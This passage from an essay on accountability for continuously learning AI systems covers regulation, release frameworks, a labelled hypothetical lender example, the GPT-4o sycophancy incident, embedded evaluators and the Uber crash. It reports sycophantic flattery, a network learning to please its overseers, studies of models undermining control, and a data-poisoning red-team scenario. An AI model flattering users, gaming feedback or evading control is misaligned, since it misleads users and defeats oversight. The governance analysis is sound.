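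The lender would also have duties. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Constantino (2025) argues in *Accountable AI* that the Act's oversight requirements bind developers and users together, because oversight by only one of them would defeat its purpose. The supplier has to build a network that people can oversee, and the lender has to appoint competent people to oversee it.

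The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, and companies that sign it agree to divide responsibility for severe risks into four parts. A board committee, for example, oversees the risks, executives such as the head of research are responsible for managing them, another executive supports and monitors that work, and an internal auditor or outside assessor checks it. The executive who monitors the risks must not also run the research or product work that creates them. Companies also agree to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, which comes close to the rule that accountability should follow control.

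California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to the largest developers of frontier models. They must publish a framework that includes their internal governance practices for ensuring they follow it. They must also give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. The company is liable for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 had required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, which is nearer to the British approach.

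Neither state's law would cover a company that makes only a credit-scoring network. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, has proposed 12 "sound practices" on AI for senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). The practices were still a consultation draft in June.

### Who can refuse a release at three AI companies

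Developers of frontier models have published safety frameworks that describe how they assess severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, before releasing a model. The table compares the 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies revise these documents often, so an investigator should ask for the version in force on the day the model was released.

| | Who decides | Who advises | Who can refuse |
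|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy | Staff and outside experts who comment on the assessments | Apparently either of the two, since both have to approve |
| OpenAI | The chief executive, or a person he designates | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The board, which can reverse the decision, and its safety committee, which can delay a release |
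| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body, which judges whether the case for safety is adequate | Staff who prepare that case | The same body, by finding the case inadequate |

OpenAI's framework is the clearest about who decides, because it makes the chief executive or his delegate responsible for the final decision and for accepting any remaining risk. The advisers cannot block a release, but the board can. At Anthropic, a second executive must agree, though his independence depends partly on who can replace him. Google DeepMind's framework names no individual who answers for the decision, so a regulator would first have to find out who sat on the body that made it.

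The last column lists nobody from outside these companies. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an outsider and concluded in October that no laboratory had yet described one. Outside evaluators have gained more access since 2025, but access does not give them authority to stop a release.

The frameworks also assume that a release is a distinct event. That works for a new frontier model, but Cursor can release several versions of its coding agent in a day, and no chief executive could consider each one properly. Instead, a named executive would have to approve a period of learning, with limits on what may change and an end date. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents. Each agent would have a named owner, who would state its purpose in one line. The agent could do only what that purpose requires, and it would shut down on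 a set date unless someone extended its permission.

### Objections to naming one executive

HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that critics have called it unduly burdensome to make a manager answer for a system she doesn't fully understand, and that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect a certain level of understanding. The critics would be right if the regime punished managers for every failure, but it requires only reasonable steps. If a manager cannot get a clear explanation of a system, one such step is to withhold approval.

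A more serious worry is that managers will focus on protecting themselves. If an executive expects a regulator to read her files, she may order reports that nobody uses and have lawyers rewrite the ones that matter. British firms complained of unnecessary costs in the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation 2025* (2025), but also recognised the value of direct accountability. The government has since decided on reforms meant to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability, according to its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*.

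A record written before a decision is worth the effort because it can change the decision. Whoever writes "the engineers asked for a test and I refused" has to read that sentence before signing it. Rosenbacke and colleagues think each consequential decision should have a record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. They warn that if people add the challenge to the record after the decision, the record shows only that somebody heard the objection, not that it could have made a difference. A company can test for defensive paperwork by counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. If none did in a year, either the decisions were exceptionally good or the record has no effect on them.

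Personal liability might also discourage people from reporting problems. An executive who has to act on every warning she receives may prefer to receive none, and her staff may notice. Staley's first case shows how far a chief executive can go when a report is unwelcome, although that report did not concern a failure for which he might have been fined. Rosenbacke and colleagues want only an independent supervisor to know the names of people who challenge a decision. They compare this protection to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory without being punished. Ruling out ignorance as a defence also helps. Under the British regime, a regulator can consider what a manager ought to have known, so managers gain little by discouraging bad news.

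Executives may also become too cautious if regulators judge them by results. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. The lender's executive could likewise refuse every applicant for whom the network's prediction is uncertain, which would make her figures look better but deny loans to more creditworthy people. So a review should judge what she knew and how she decided, and her statement should make her responsible for wrongful refusals as well as bad loans.

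A company might also give the job to someone without the authority to do it. Schmitt counted 258 organisations worldwide with a chief-level AI executive in August 2026, about half in new posts and half in existing ones with AI added to the title. A new title does not bring authority over releases or budgets. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a person senior enough for naming them to be meaningful, and for evidence that somebody has used or tested the power to stop the system. More simply, a board reading a draft statement can check whether the named executive would need anyone else's permission to halt the network and, if so, have that person named in the statement.

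Insurance and indemnities can weaken personal liability too, as when insurers paid the Boeing directors' settlement. The FCA's rules forbid a firm to pay a fine the regulator imposes on one of its managers, or to arrange insurance against it, but insurance may pay for her legal defence. A fine of £81,620 is also small compared with many executives' pay. The public finding and the possible loss of her career, which insurance cannot cover, are probably greater deterrents for a senior manager.

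Giorgos Tsetis (2026) argues for going further in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*. He co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and says that personal legal responsibility made him worry about dangers that were not on any checklist. He wants consequences for AI executives who release systems they know to be seriously risky, underfund their safety teams or hide problems, but not for every failure. He invests in Anthropic and xAI, so his proposal would burden companies in which he has a stake. However, his evidence is his own memory of selling a product that, unlike an AI system that keeps learning, did not change after customers bought it.

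The objections are stronger against severe penalties than against naming the executive. A company can name someone, require her to explain her decisions and remove her if she cannot, without exposing her to prison or ruin. Even that would give her a reason to ask for the missing test before release.

### A statement of responsibilities for the lender and its supplier

Suppose the lender is British and the supplier wants its network to keep learning. An assessor checked the supplier's engineers in February 2027 and found that the network had changed on two days for which they had recorded no update. The engineers can stop the learning but cannot reliably say what is changing, so the supplier's senior management has to answer for the network until the engineers pass a new check. The lender and the supplier each name one executive. The people and dates in this example are invented.

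| | Supplier | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Name and post | Maria Lindt, chief operating officer, from 1 March 2027 | James Okoro, chief credit officer, from 1 March 2027 |
| Answers for | How the network functions, what it learns, and refusals that result from what it has learned | The decision to use the scores, the lawfulness of refusals, and loan officers' freedom to override |
| Does not answer for | Refusals that loan officers make against the network's advice | How the network learns, unless he knew of a problem and went on using the scores |
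| May decide alone | Delay an update, freeze the network, hire testers within an agreed budget | Stop using the scores and send all applications to loan officers |
| Who else may stop it | Any engineer on duty, without asking | The head of lending, when Okoro is away |
| May restart it | Lindt, after giving the board written reasons | Okoro, after seeing Lindt's reasons |
| Must receive | Every update, every change that nobody forecast, every request for tests or staff that a manager refused | Refusal rates by town and ethnic group, complaints, and notice of changes from Lindt |
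| Answers to | The supplier's board, and the lender under their contract | The lender's board and the FCA |
| Ends | Permission to learn lapses on 31 May 2027 unless Lindt renews it | Approval to use the scores lapses on the same day |

The two columns overlap on purpose. If the network wrongly refuses people in one town, Lindt has to explain what it learned and Okoro has to explain why the lender kept using the scores. Neither can reduce their own duty by pointing to the other's. Okoro is in much the same position as Abarca was at TSB. *The Mills Review* (Ireland, 2026) objects that lenders carry the risk for outside AI they cannot fully audit. The contract should therefore give Okoro a right to the supplier's test results, and if the supplier refuses, he has a good reason not to buy.

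Even with the statement in place, the engineers still have to explain their own work, for instance why their list of updates was incomplete. Once they pass a new check, the supplier should amend Lindt's column so that they answer for how the network functions and what it learns, and she answers for giving them the time, staff and authority they need.

Lindt also records each decision to let the network learn. Her first entry might show that the engineers had supplied forecasts for the next three months, that the head of testing had objected because no test compared scores between ethnic groups, and that Lindt had postponed the start by two weeks so the engineers could build one. It would name the version they could return to and the engineer who had practised restoring it. If she had overruled the objection, the entry would include her reasons and the date the board read them.

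Replacing the responsible executive needs particular care when the system keeps changing. Since April 2026, a British firm that loses a senior manager has had 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, who can act in the role until the regulator decides (FCA, 2026). A network that updates every five hours would update about 400 times in those 12 weeks. Each company should therefore name a deputy in advance and let the system's permission to learn lapse on the day the executive leaves. The successor then has to renew it herself, using a written handover that lists the current version, the results of the last check, every open warning and every request her predecessor refused. If the handover shows an unexplained fall in one town's scores and she renews the permission anyway, she answers for the decision from that day, and her predecessor still answers for leaving the fall unexplained.

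## Monitoring and feedback that senior management must provide

Maria Lindt, the supplier's executive in that example, is supposed to hear about every change in the network that nobody predicted. She will hear about one only if somebody has time to look for it and dares to report it. When an AI system keeps learning, Grote and colleagues hold the senior managers of both companies accountable for "endorsing" monitoring and feedback systems. "Endorsing" is too weak a word, because an executive can endorse a review team without funding one.

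### Why the duty belongs to senior management

Executives must provide monitoring and feedback even when the engineers have passed the check and answer for the network themselves. An engineer with complete control of the network still can't hire people to review its decisions. The loan officers work for another company, so she can't give them time to describe a score that looked odd. She also can't promise a junior colleague that he will keep his job after reporting her manager's mistake. Executives can do all of this, and under US company law directors and officers are already expected to set up some system for reporting problems.

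Engineers who ignore a clear alarm answer for that, but if the alarm came two weeks late because the company had too few reviewers, the executives who set the size of the team answer for the delay.

Testing before release cannot replace monitoring afterwards. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that systems often do well in controlled tests and then behave unpredictably in real use. They want companies to keep watching results after release, with set routes for passing problems upwards. They also describe a badly designed monitoring job, in which a therapist oversees several chatbots at once and has to take over whenever one produces a worrying reply. She is responsible for failures but has little power to prevent them. A reviewer at the lender would be in the same position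 if she could flag bad refusals but nobody had to read her flags.

Grote and colleagues borrow three habits from *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), by the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe. Organisations that cope well with surprises search for small irregularities before they grow, build up the capacity to recover and learn from failure, and welcome expertise from people of any rank. Weick and Sutcliffe drew on workplaces such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations, where people usually notice a serious failure at once. A wrongly refused loan can go unnoticed because the applicant often assumes that the lender had a good reason. Searching for small irregularities therefore requires far more deliberate effort at a lender than on an aircraft carrier.

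### What to record and what to review

For each decision, the lender and the supplier should record which version of the network produced the score, what information it received, what the loan officer did with the score and, later, whether the borrower repaid. For each update, they should record the source of the new data, the engineers' forecast and the test results. Without the version number, an engineer who finds a bad refusal cannot tell which update caused it or whether the fault is still there.

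Software can check every decision, for example by comparing refusal rates between towns each night or counting how often loan officers override the score. But these checks can't show whether a particular refusal was wrong, so people have to read some of the files. A reviewer might find that a debt belonged to somebody else, or that a careful loan officer with the whole file would have approved the loan. Reviewers can't know whether a refused applicant would have repaid, which is one more reason to approve a small random share of low-scoring applicants.

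The lender should choose most of these files at random. If reviewers read only the files that customers complain about, they will miss errors that nobody complains about. But a purely random sample can overlook a fault that affects few people. If one decision in a hundred concerns the town whose factory closed, and the error rate there jumps from 1 to 10 per cent, the lender's overall error rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A reviewer who reads 200 random files a day will see about two from the town.

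If she instead reads 30 files from that town and raises the alarm at two or more errors, she has an 82 per cent chance of noticing. The chance of a false alarm is about 4 per cent. She can finish this in a morning, whereas the random sample would take about 15 days to include 30 files from the town. The lender can't test every group every day, because that many small tests will always produce some false alarms, but it can test the groups in rotation and more often where the nightly checks look odd.

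Loan officers also need a direct way to report what they see. A button beside the score could send a short note to the supplier's engineers and to James Okoro, the lender's named executive. For highly adaptive systems, Grote and colleagues recommend close feedback between users and developers throughout the system's life. They also describe a company where this feedback needed a go-between. Managers and employees were reluctant to hand over staff assessments that data scientists wanted for a hiring tool they were building. The personnel department persuaded them that the data would lead to better hiring decisions, and explained to the data scientists what the law and ethics allowed. The lender could give one experienced loan officer a similar job, with time set aside for it. She should make sure everyone who sends a note gets an answer, because people soon stop reporting problems if they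 hear nothing back.

### How many cases to review

Suppose the lender has grown and now makes 50,000 decisions a day. Reviewers know from long experience that 1 per cent of them are wrong. After an update, the rate rises to 1.5 per cent, which adds 250 errors a day.

A random sample will contain a few more or fewer errors than average by chance, so reviewers need enough cases to tell a real rise from bad luck. The usual standard accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a change, up or down, when nothing has changed, and asks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With a known baseline $p_0 = 0.01$ and a new rate $p_1 = 0.015$, the number of cases is

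$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2} \approx 3{,}500.$$

The table shows how long that takes if reviewing starts on the day the errors rise, each case takes five minutes to review, and the network updates every five hours.

| Cases reviewed a day | Reviewers needed | Days to reach 3,500 cases | Extra errors by then | Updates by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
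| 200 | About 2 | About 18 | About 4,400 | About 85 |
| 500 | About 6 | About 7 | About 1,800 | About 34 |
| 1,000 | About 11 | Under 4 | About 900 | About 17 |

The 18-day delay depends on how many reviewers the company employs, and executives set that number. Engineers cannot shorten the delay by working harder on the network.

They can also estimate what the decision is worth. Nine more reviewers at €300 a day cost about €985,000 a year. Raising reviews from 200 to 1,000 a day prevents about 3,500 errors each time such a fault occurs. If each error costs the lender and the applicant a combined €500, as in the earlier example, that saves €1.75 million. The larger team therefore pays for itself if the network develops a fault like this at least once every 21 months. But part of the saving goes to applicants, so an executive who counts only the lender's money will choose too small a team.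 The record of her decision should show whose losses she counted.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes reviewers recognise every error they read. Percy and d'Avila Garcez compare looking for mistakes in fluent AI text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph, a task badly suited to human attention. If the lender's reviewers catch only four errors in five, they see a rise from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent and need about 4,400 cases, which takes 22 days at 200 a day. The lender can measure how many errors reviewers miss by slipping files with known mistakes into their work.

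The network will also keep changing while reviewers count, so the fault may grow or disappear before they finish. This is another argument for slower updates.

### From an alarm to a corrected network

The lender needs two alarms. The first covers a single day's 1,000 reviews, which should turn up about ten errors if the error rate is 1 per cent. If it is set to go off at 20 errors, it will give a false alarm roughly once in 300 working days and have a 98 per cent chance of catching a jump to 3 per cent on the day it happens. But it has only about a 12 per cent chance each day of catching a rise to 1.5 per cent, so the second alarm covers the whole sample of 3,500. Both should use a fixed baseline from a fully tested version so that they can detect a slow decline.

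An alarm should go to Lindt, Okoro and the engineer on duty at the same time, so that nobody in between can delay it. The engineer has an hour to decide whether to stop the learning, and if she does nothing, the software freezes the network and restores the last fully tested version. Under their statement of responsibilities, only Lindt can then restart the learning, and Okoro decides whether the lender should keep using the scores. A day without learning does little harm, so the companies can tolerate some false alarms. A hospital that relied on a system to warn of heart attacks would have to be more careful about what an automatic stop switched off.

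The engineers then try to reproduce the fault in a sandbox, a copy of the system where they can experiment without affecting real applicants. Once they find the cause, they correct the data, the learning method or the limits on the network, and test the correction in the sandbox. They add the faulty cases to the short test that every later update has to pass. Otherwise the network could learn the same mistake again in the spring, when the people who remember it have moved on. Meanwhile, Okoro's staff search the records for other applicants the fault affected and reopen their applications.

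Both companies should also write an incident report for each fault, even if reviewers caught it before anyone was harmed. Grote and colleagues recommend studying failures this way, alongside advance risk assessments and early sandbox trials. The companies should use the report to explain why nobody found the fault sooner. If the reason is that a manager cut the number of reviews, they should state that as plainly as they would a mistake in the code.

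Provoking faults with a red team is faster than waiting for them to appear. A learning system gives attackers an extra opening, because they can try to teach it something false. A group of fraudsters could take out dozens of small loans from the lender and repay them promptly, until the network learned that people with their kind of job and address were reliable. They would then borrow large sums and disappear. The red team can try this in the sandbox with invented borrowers and find out how many small loans it takes to mislead the network.

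It is dangerous to send loan officers' approval or disapproval of each score straight back into training. This would be an easy way to have the network correct itself, but the network might learn to give loan officers the scores they like.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

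OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. For each one, engineers trained the model further with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. This time they added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when they tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the reward based on their ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

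The new version's scores for mathematics, coding and conversation generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before launch, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress, and they could not directly block a launch. The company also had experienced staff talk to each new model at length, which it called "vibe checks". None of them named sycophancy as the problem, but some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone.

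Some testers felt uneasy about an update that had passed its tests, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". Its account says only that "we" made this choice, without naming an executive, team or committee, so a reader cannot tell who weighed the testers' unease or who could have overruled them.

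| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Finished the release and began watching early use |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and, late that night, changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI's first, short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer explanation on 2 May set out changes to the launch process. OpenAI would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give its testers' impressions more weight, and sometimes let volunteers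 try a model before launch. It would also announce small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the effects to be subtle.

GPT-4o was not learning continuously. OpenAI trained a separate version, chose when to release it and had a fixed earlier version to return to. Its engineers therefore had a good deal of control and could undo the update within about a day of deciding to. If users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had adjusted the weights a little every few hours, there would have been no launch to approve and no obvious version to restore. The flattery would have increased gradually and might not have become unmistakable over a single weekend.

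The failure was in the feedback system around the model. The company used the same kind of approval to reward the model in training and to judge whether it was ready, and people who enjoy flattery are poor judges of when it is excessive. The only useful warning came from the testers. It reached whoever made the decision, but the launch process did not specify how much weight to give it against the numbers. Managers should answer for these faults because they organised the launch. Requiring a company to stop every release that makes someone uneasy would be too strict, but it could give testers the right to delay a release for a few days while somebody designs a test for their concern.

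### Whether warnings reach the top

Two people who left AI companies in 2026 made much broader complaints. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but he judged current models to be low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

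A resignation of this kind can mean that a warning never reached the executives, or that they understood it and disagreed. Hubinger's estimate suggests that the danger was known at Anthropic, so the dispute was probably about what the company should do. Executives are accountable for the reporting system if a warning never reaches them. If they receive the warning and carry on, they have to justify that decision, and they cannot do so by pointing to a good reporting system.

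OpenAI's reply does not show which of these happened, because the company could have given the same general assurance about controls in either case. An investigator would need to see what Robinson wrote to his managers before he left, who read it, and what they changed.

A board can find out sooner by interviewing every departing member of the safety staff, without executives in the room, about what they reported and what answer they received. At the supplier, a director could also pick five warnings at random each quarter and trace each one from the engineer who raised it to the person who decided what to do. If three of them stopped at the head of engineering, she would know where to look. Employees who stay matter even more, because someone who has resigned can no longer stop the network.

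### Outside evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026, both companies announced that they would let outside researchers work inside them as embedded evaluators, which would give bad news another way to get out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a model just before release is not enough. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and many risks depend on procedures around the model, such as how the company responds to worrying behaviour. The argument is even stronger for a system that keeps learning, because it has no final version to test.

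Anthropic moved first, announcing in September a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models. This is the right principle, since an executive could otherwise treat an evaluator's presence as approval. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry looking safe.

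METR, the nonprofit that studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, followed in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it has six people in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. The article also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require some redactions. Anthropic used that right heavily in METR's November assessment, explaining that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

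Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies the arrangement on the grounds that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, partly because some of it would help malicious people. Evaluators can see the evidence on the public's behalf.

In November, OpenAI signed up four organisations for embedded assessments on varying terms: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that they can publicly explain the limits they worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception.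 All four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Critics told NPR that the access OpenAI gives outside evaluators falls well short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on a pre-approved list. None of the evaluators can read the staff's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak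 to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

Of these limits, the one on conversations does the most to block warnings. The engineer with the worst news may not be on an evaluator's list of approved contacts, and he will hesitate to speak if his employer has to be told first. Companies have reasons for some control, since a careless conversation could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. They could guard against that by binding evaluators to secrecy and reviewing what they publish, while leaving employees free to talk to them.

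Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation programmes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Evaluators can question and judge a company but cannot impose consequences, so they are only part of what Bovens calls a forum. The supplier's board could lend them some of its authority. If an embedded evaluator reported that reviewers were missing errors in one town, the board could require Lindt to reply in writing within a week or freeze the network.

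### When records become surveillance

This monitoring produces detailed records of people as well as of the network. The logs show how fast each reviewer works, how often each loan officer overrides a score and which engineer approved a bad update. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems about how record-keeping had affected their organisations.

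Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive. Some colleagues had become more careful and thorough. But 47 respondents said their employers used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the records. One wrote of an "Orwellian feeling", and others described colleagues who had become depressed or less active. In one organisation, people altered records in bulk to meet their targets and changed them back after the audit. Only 18 respondents were concerned that somebody might reuse the records for another purpose.

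The researchers recruited respondents through an online platform, and most had no more than five years' experience. Respondents were also describing their colleagues' reactions, which they may have misread. So the survey shows that such side effects occur, but not how common they are.

With a learning network, the side effects can extend to the system itself. Suppose the lender's branch managers see that one loan officer overrides twice as many scores as her colleagues, and ask her why she is so slow. She starts accepting scores she would once have questioned. The lender loses her judgement, and the falling number of overrides makes the network look more accurate than it is. If the supplier also trains the network on loan officers' decisions, the mistakes she accepts are used as examples of correct scores.

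Executives can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what the records are for. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict their use for watching workers, and data-protection principles in many countries already require organisations to collect only what they need for a stated purpose and to delete it afterwards. Accountability requires names for a few decisions, such as restarting the learning or turning down a request for more reviewers, but rarely for routine reviews and overrides. For those, the lender can replace names with codes, keep the key away from line managers, and let an investigator use it only when there is evidence of deliberate wrongdoing.

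## Working out who answers after a failure

Suppose the lender's reviewers discover in late May 2027 that the network has been wrongly refusing people in one town for three weeks. Maria Lindt and James Okoro both have to explain themselves, because their companies named them in advance. But their statements of responsibilities don't show what went wrong, or whether an engineer or the supplier's finance director contributed. The two boards therefore appoint an investigator who has never worked for either company.

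On her first day she should tell both companies to stop deleting records and to save every version of the network they still have. Interviews can wait a few days, but a company may overwrite old weights at any time.

### The investigator's questions

| Question | Where to look | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which version acted, and what had it learned from? | Decision logs, saved weights and memory, the data behind each update | Old versions that somebody overwrote to save storage |
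| What did the developers know, and what could they change? | Forecasts, test results, access rights, messages from the time | Doubts that engineers only mentioned in conversation |
| Who set the release date, the budget and the limits? | Signed approvals, successive drafts of budgets and schedules | The reasons for a cut, and requests that staff never made because they expected a refusal |
| Who raised warnings, and who received them? | Emails, incident reports, interviews with former staff | Proof that the recipient read and understood the warning |
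| Who answers for the design, the release and the monitoring? | The answers to the other questions | A record of who was in charge of monitoring |

A network that updates every five hours goes through about 100 versions in three weeks. The investigator can give the same applications from the town to different versions and compare the scores. If the fault stayed in the network once it appeared, she can test the middle version, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat until she finds the first faulty version, which will take about seven tests. She can then look at what the network learned just before that version. If the oldest of the 100 versions has the fault, she has to search further back.

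She should judge the engineers by what they knew and could do at the time. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. To guard against it, she can give engineers from another company the forecasts and test results up to the first faulty update and ask whether they would have stopped the learning. She also has to ignore whatever the supplier has changed since. If it hired four testers the week after the discovery, its engineers now have conditions for control that they lacked in May.

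Early drafts of a budget can be more useful than the final version. If the engineers' draft for 2027 included a test comparing scores between towns and the final budget did not, an investigator can find out who removed it. She also needs to know how specific each warning was and what the recipient did next. An email to twelve people may have left each of them assuming that another would act.

She should then reach separate conclusions about the design, the release and the monitoring, because with a single verdict she could easily end up blaming one person. The engineers might have a good explanation for the learning method they chose, while Lindt has a poor one for letting the network learn while the test was missing, and Okoro has none for halving the number of reviewers.

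The surviving evidence will probably cover junior staff better than senior managers. Software logs the exact time a loan officer accepts a score, but often nobody records why a finance director cut a budget. An investigator who simply follows the best evidence will therefore tend to focus on the most junior people. If a company has lost records it had promised to keep, the executive responsible for them should answer for the loss, although it does not prove that anyone had something to hide.

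### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own automated driving system. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

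The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates accidents so that others can prevent similar ones. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs and cameras. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it did, it discarded her past movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers also hadn't built it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

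With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second, because its designers wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. Vasquez heard no alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, whose radar might have interfered with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

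Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

But the NTSB also found that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed to the crash. The self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job. In autumn 2017 the division reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. A new tablet had made it easier to note unusual events, but the remaining operator now had to do this while watching the road.

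Managers also had reason to expect both failures that night. Uber's training course used moving dummies to prepare operators for people crossing away from crosswalks. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators using phones and dismissed nine. Yet supervisors rarely watched the video recordings of operators, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's.

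Fortune (2018) reports that Robbie Miller, a manager in the division, also warned its head, other senior executives and lawyers by email only days before the crash. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". According to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, he blamed both faulty technology and the "poor behaviour" of operators. A few days was too little time to build a safety department but enough to stop testing, since Uber halted all its tests on public roads the day after Herzberg died.

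The table applies the investigator's last question to these findings. The NTSB does not assign blame, so the right-hand column follows from the rule about control.

| | What went wrong | Who should explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The system never classified Herzberg correctly or predicted her path, and it delayed braking | The engineers who chose this design, and the managers who accepted its limits |
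| Release | Uber tested the system at night, at up to 45 miles an hour, with one operator and no safety plan | The executives who approved the tests and removed the second operator |
| Monitoring | Vasquez was not watching the road, and supervisors rarely checked the recordings | Vasquez, her supervisors, and the executives who decided how to oversee operators |

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The county prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision about charges to a neighbouring county. The prosecutor there found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a one-page letter (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons and did not discuss individual executives.

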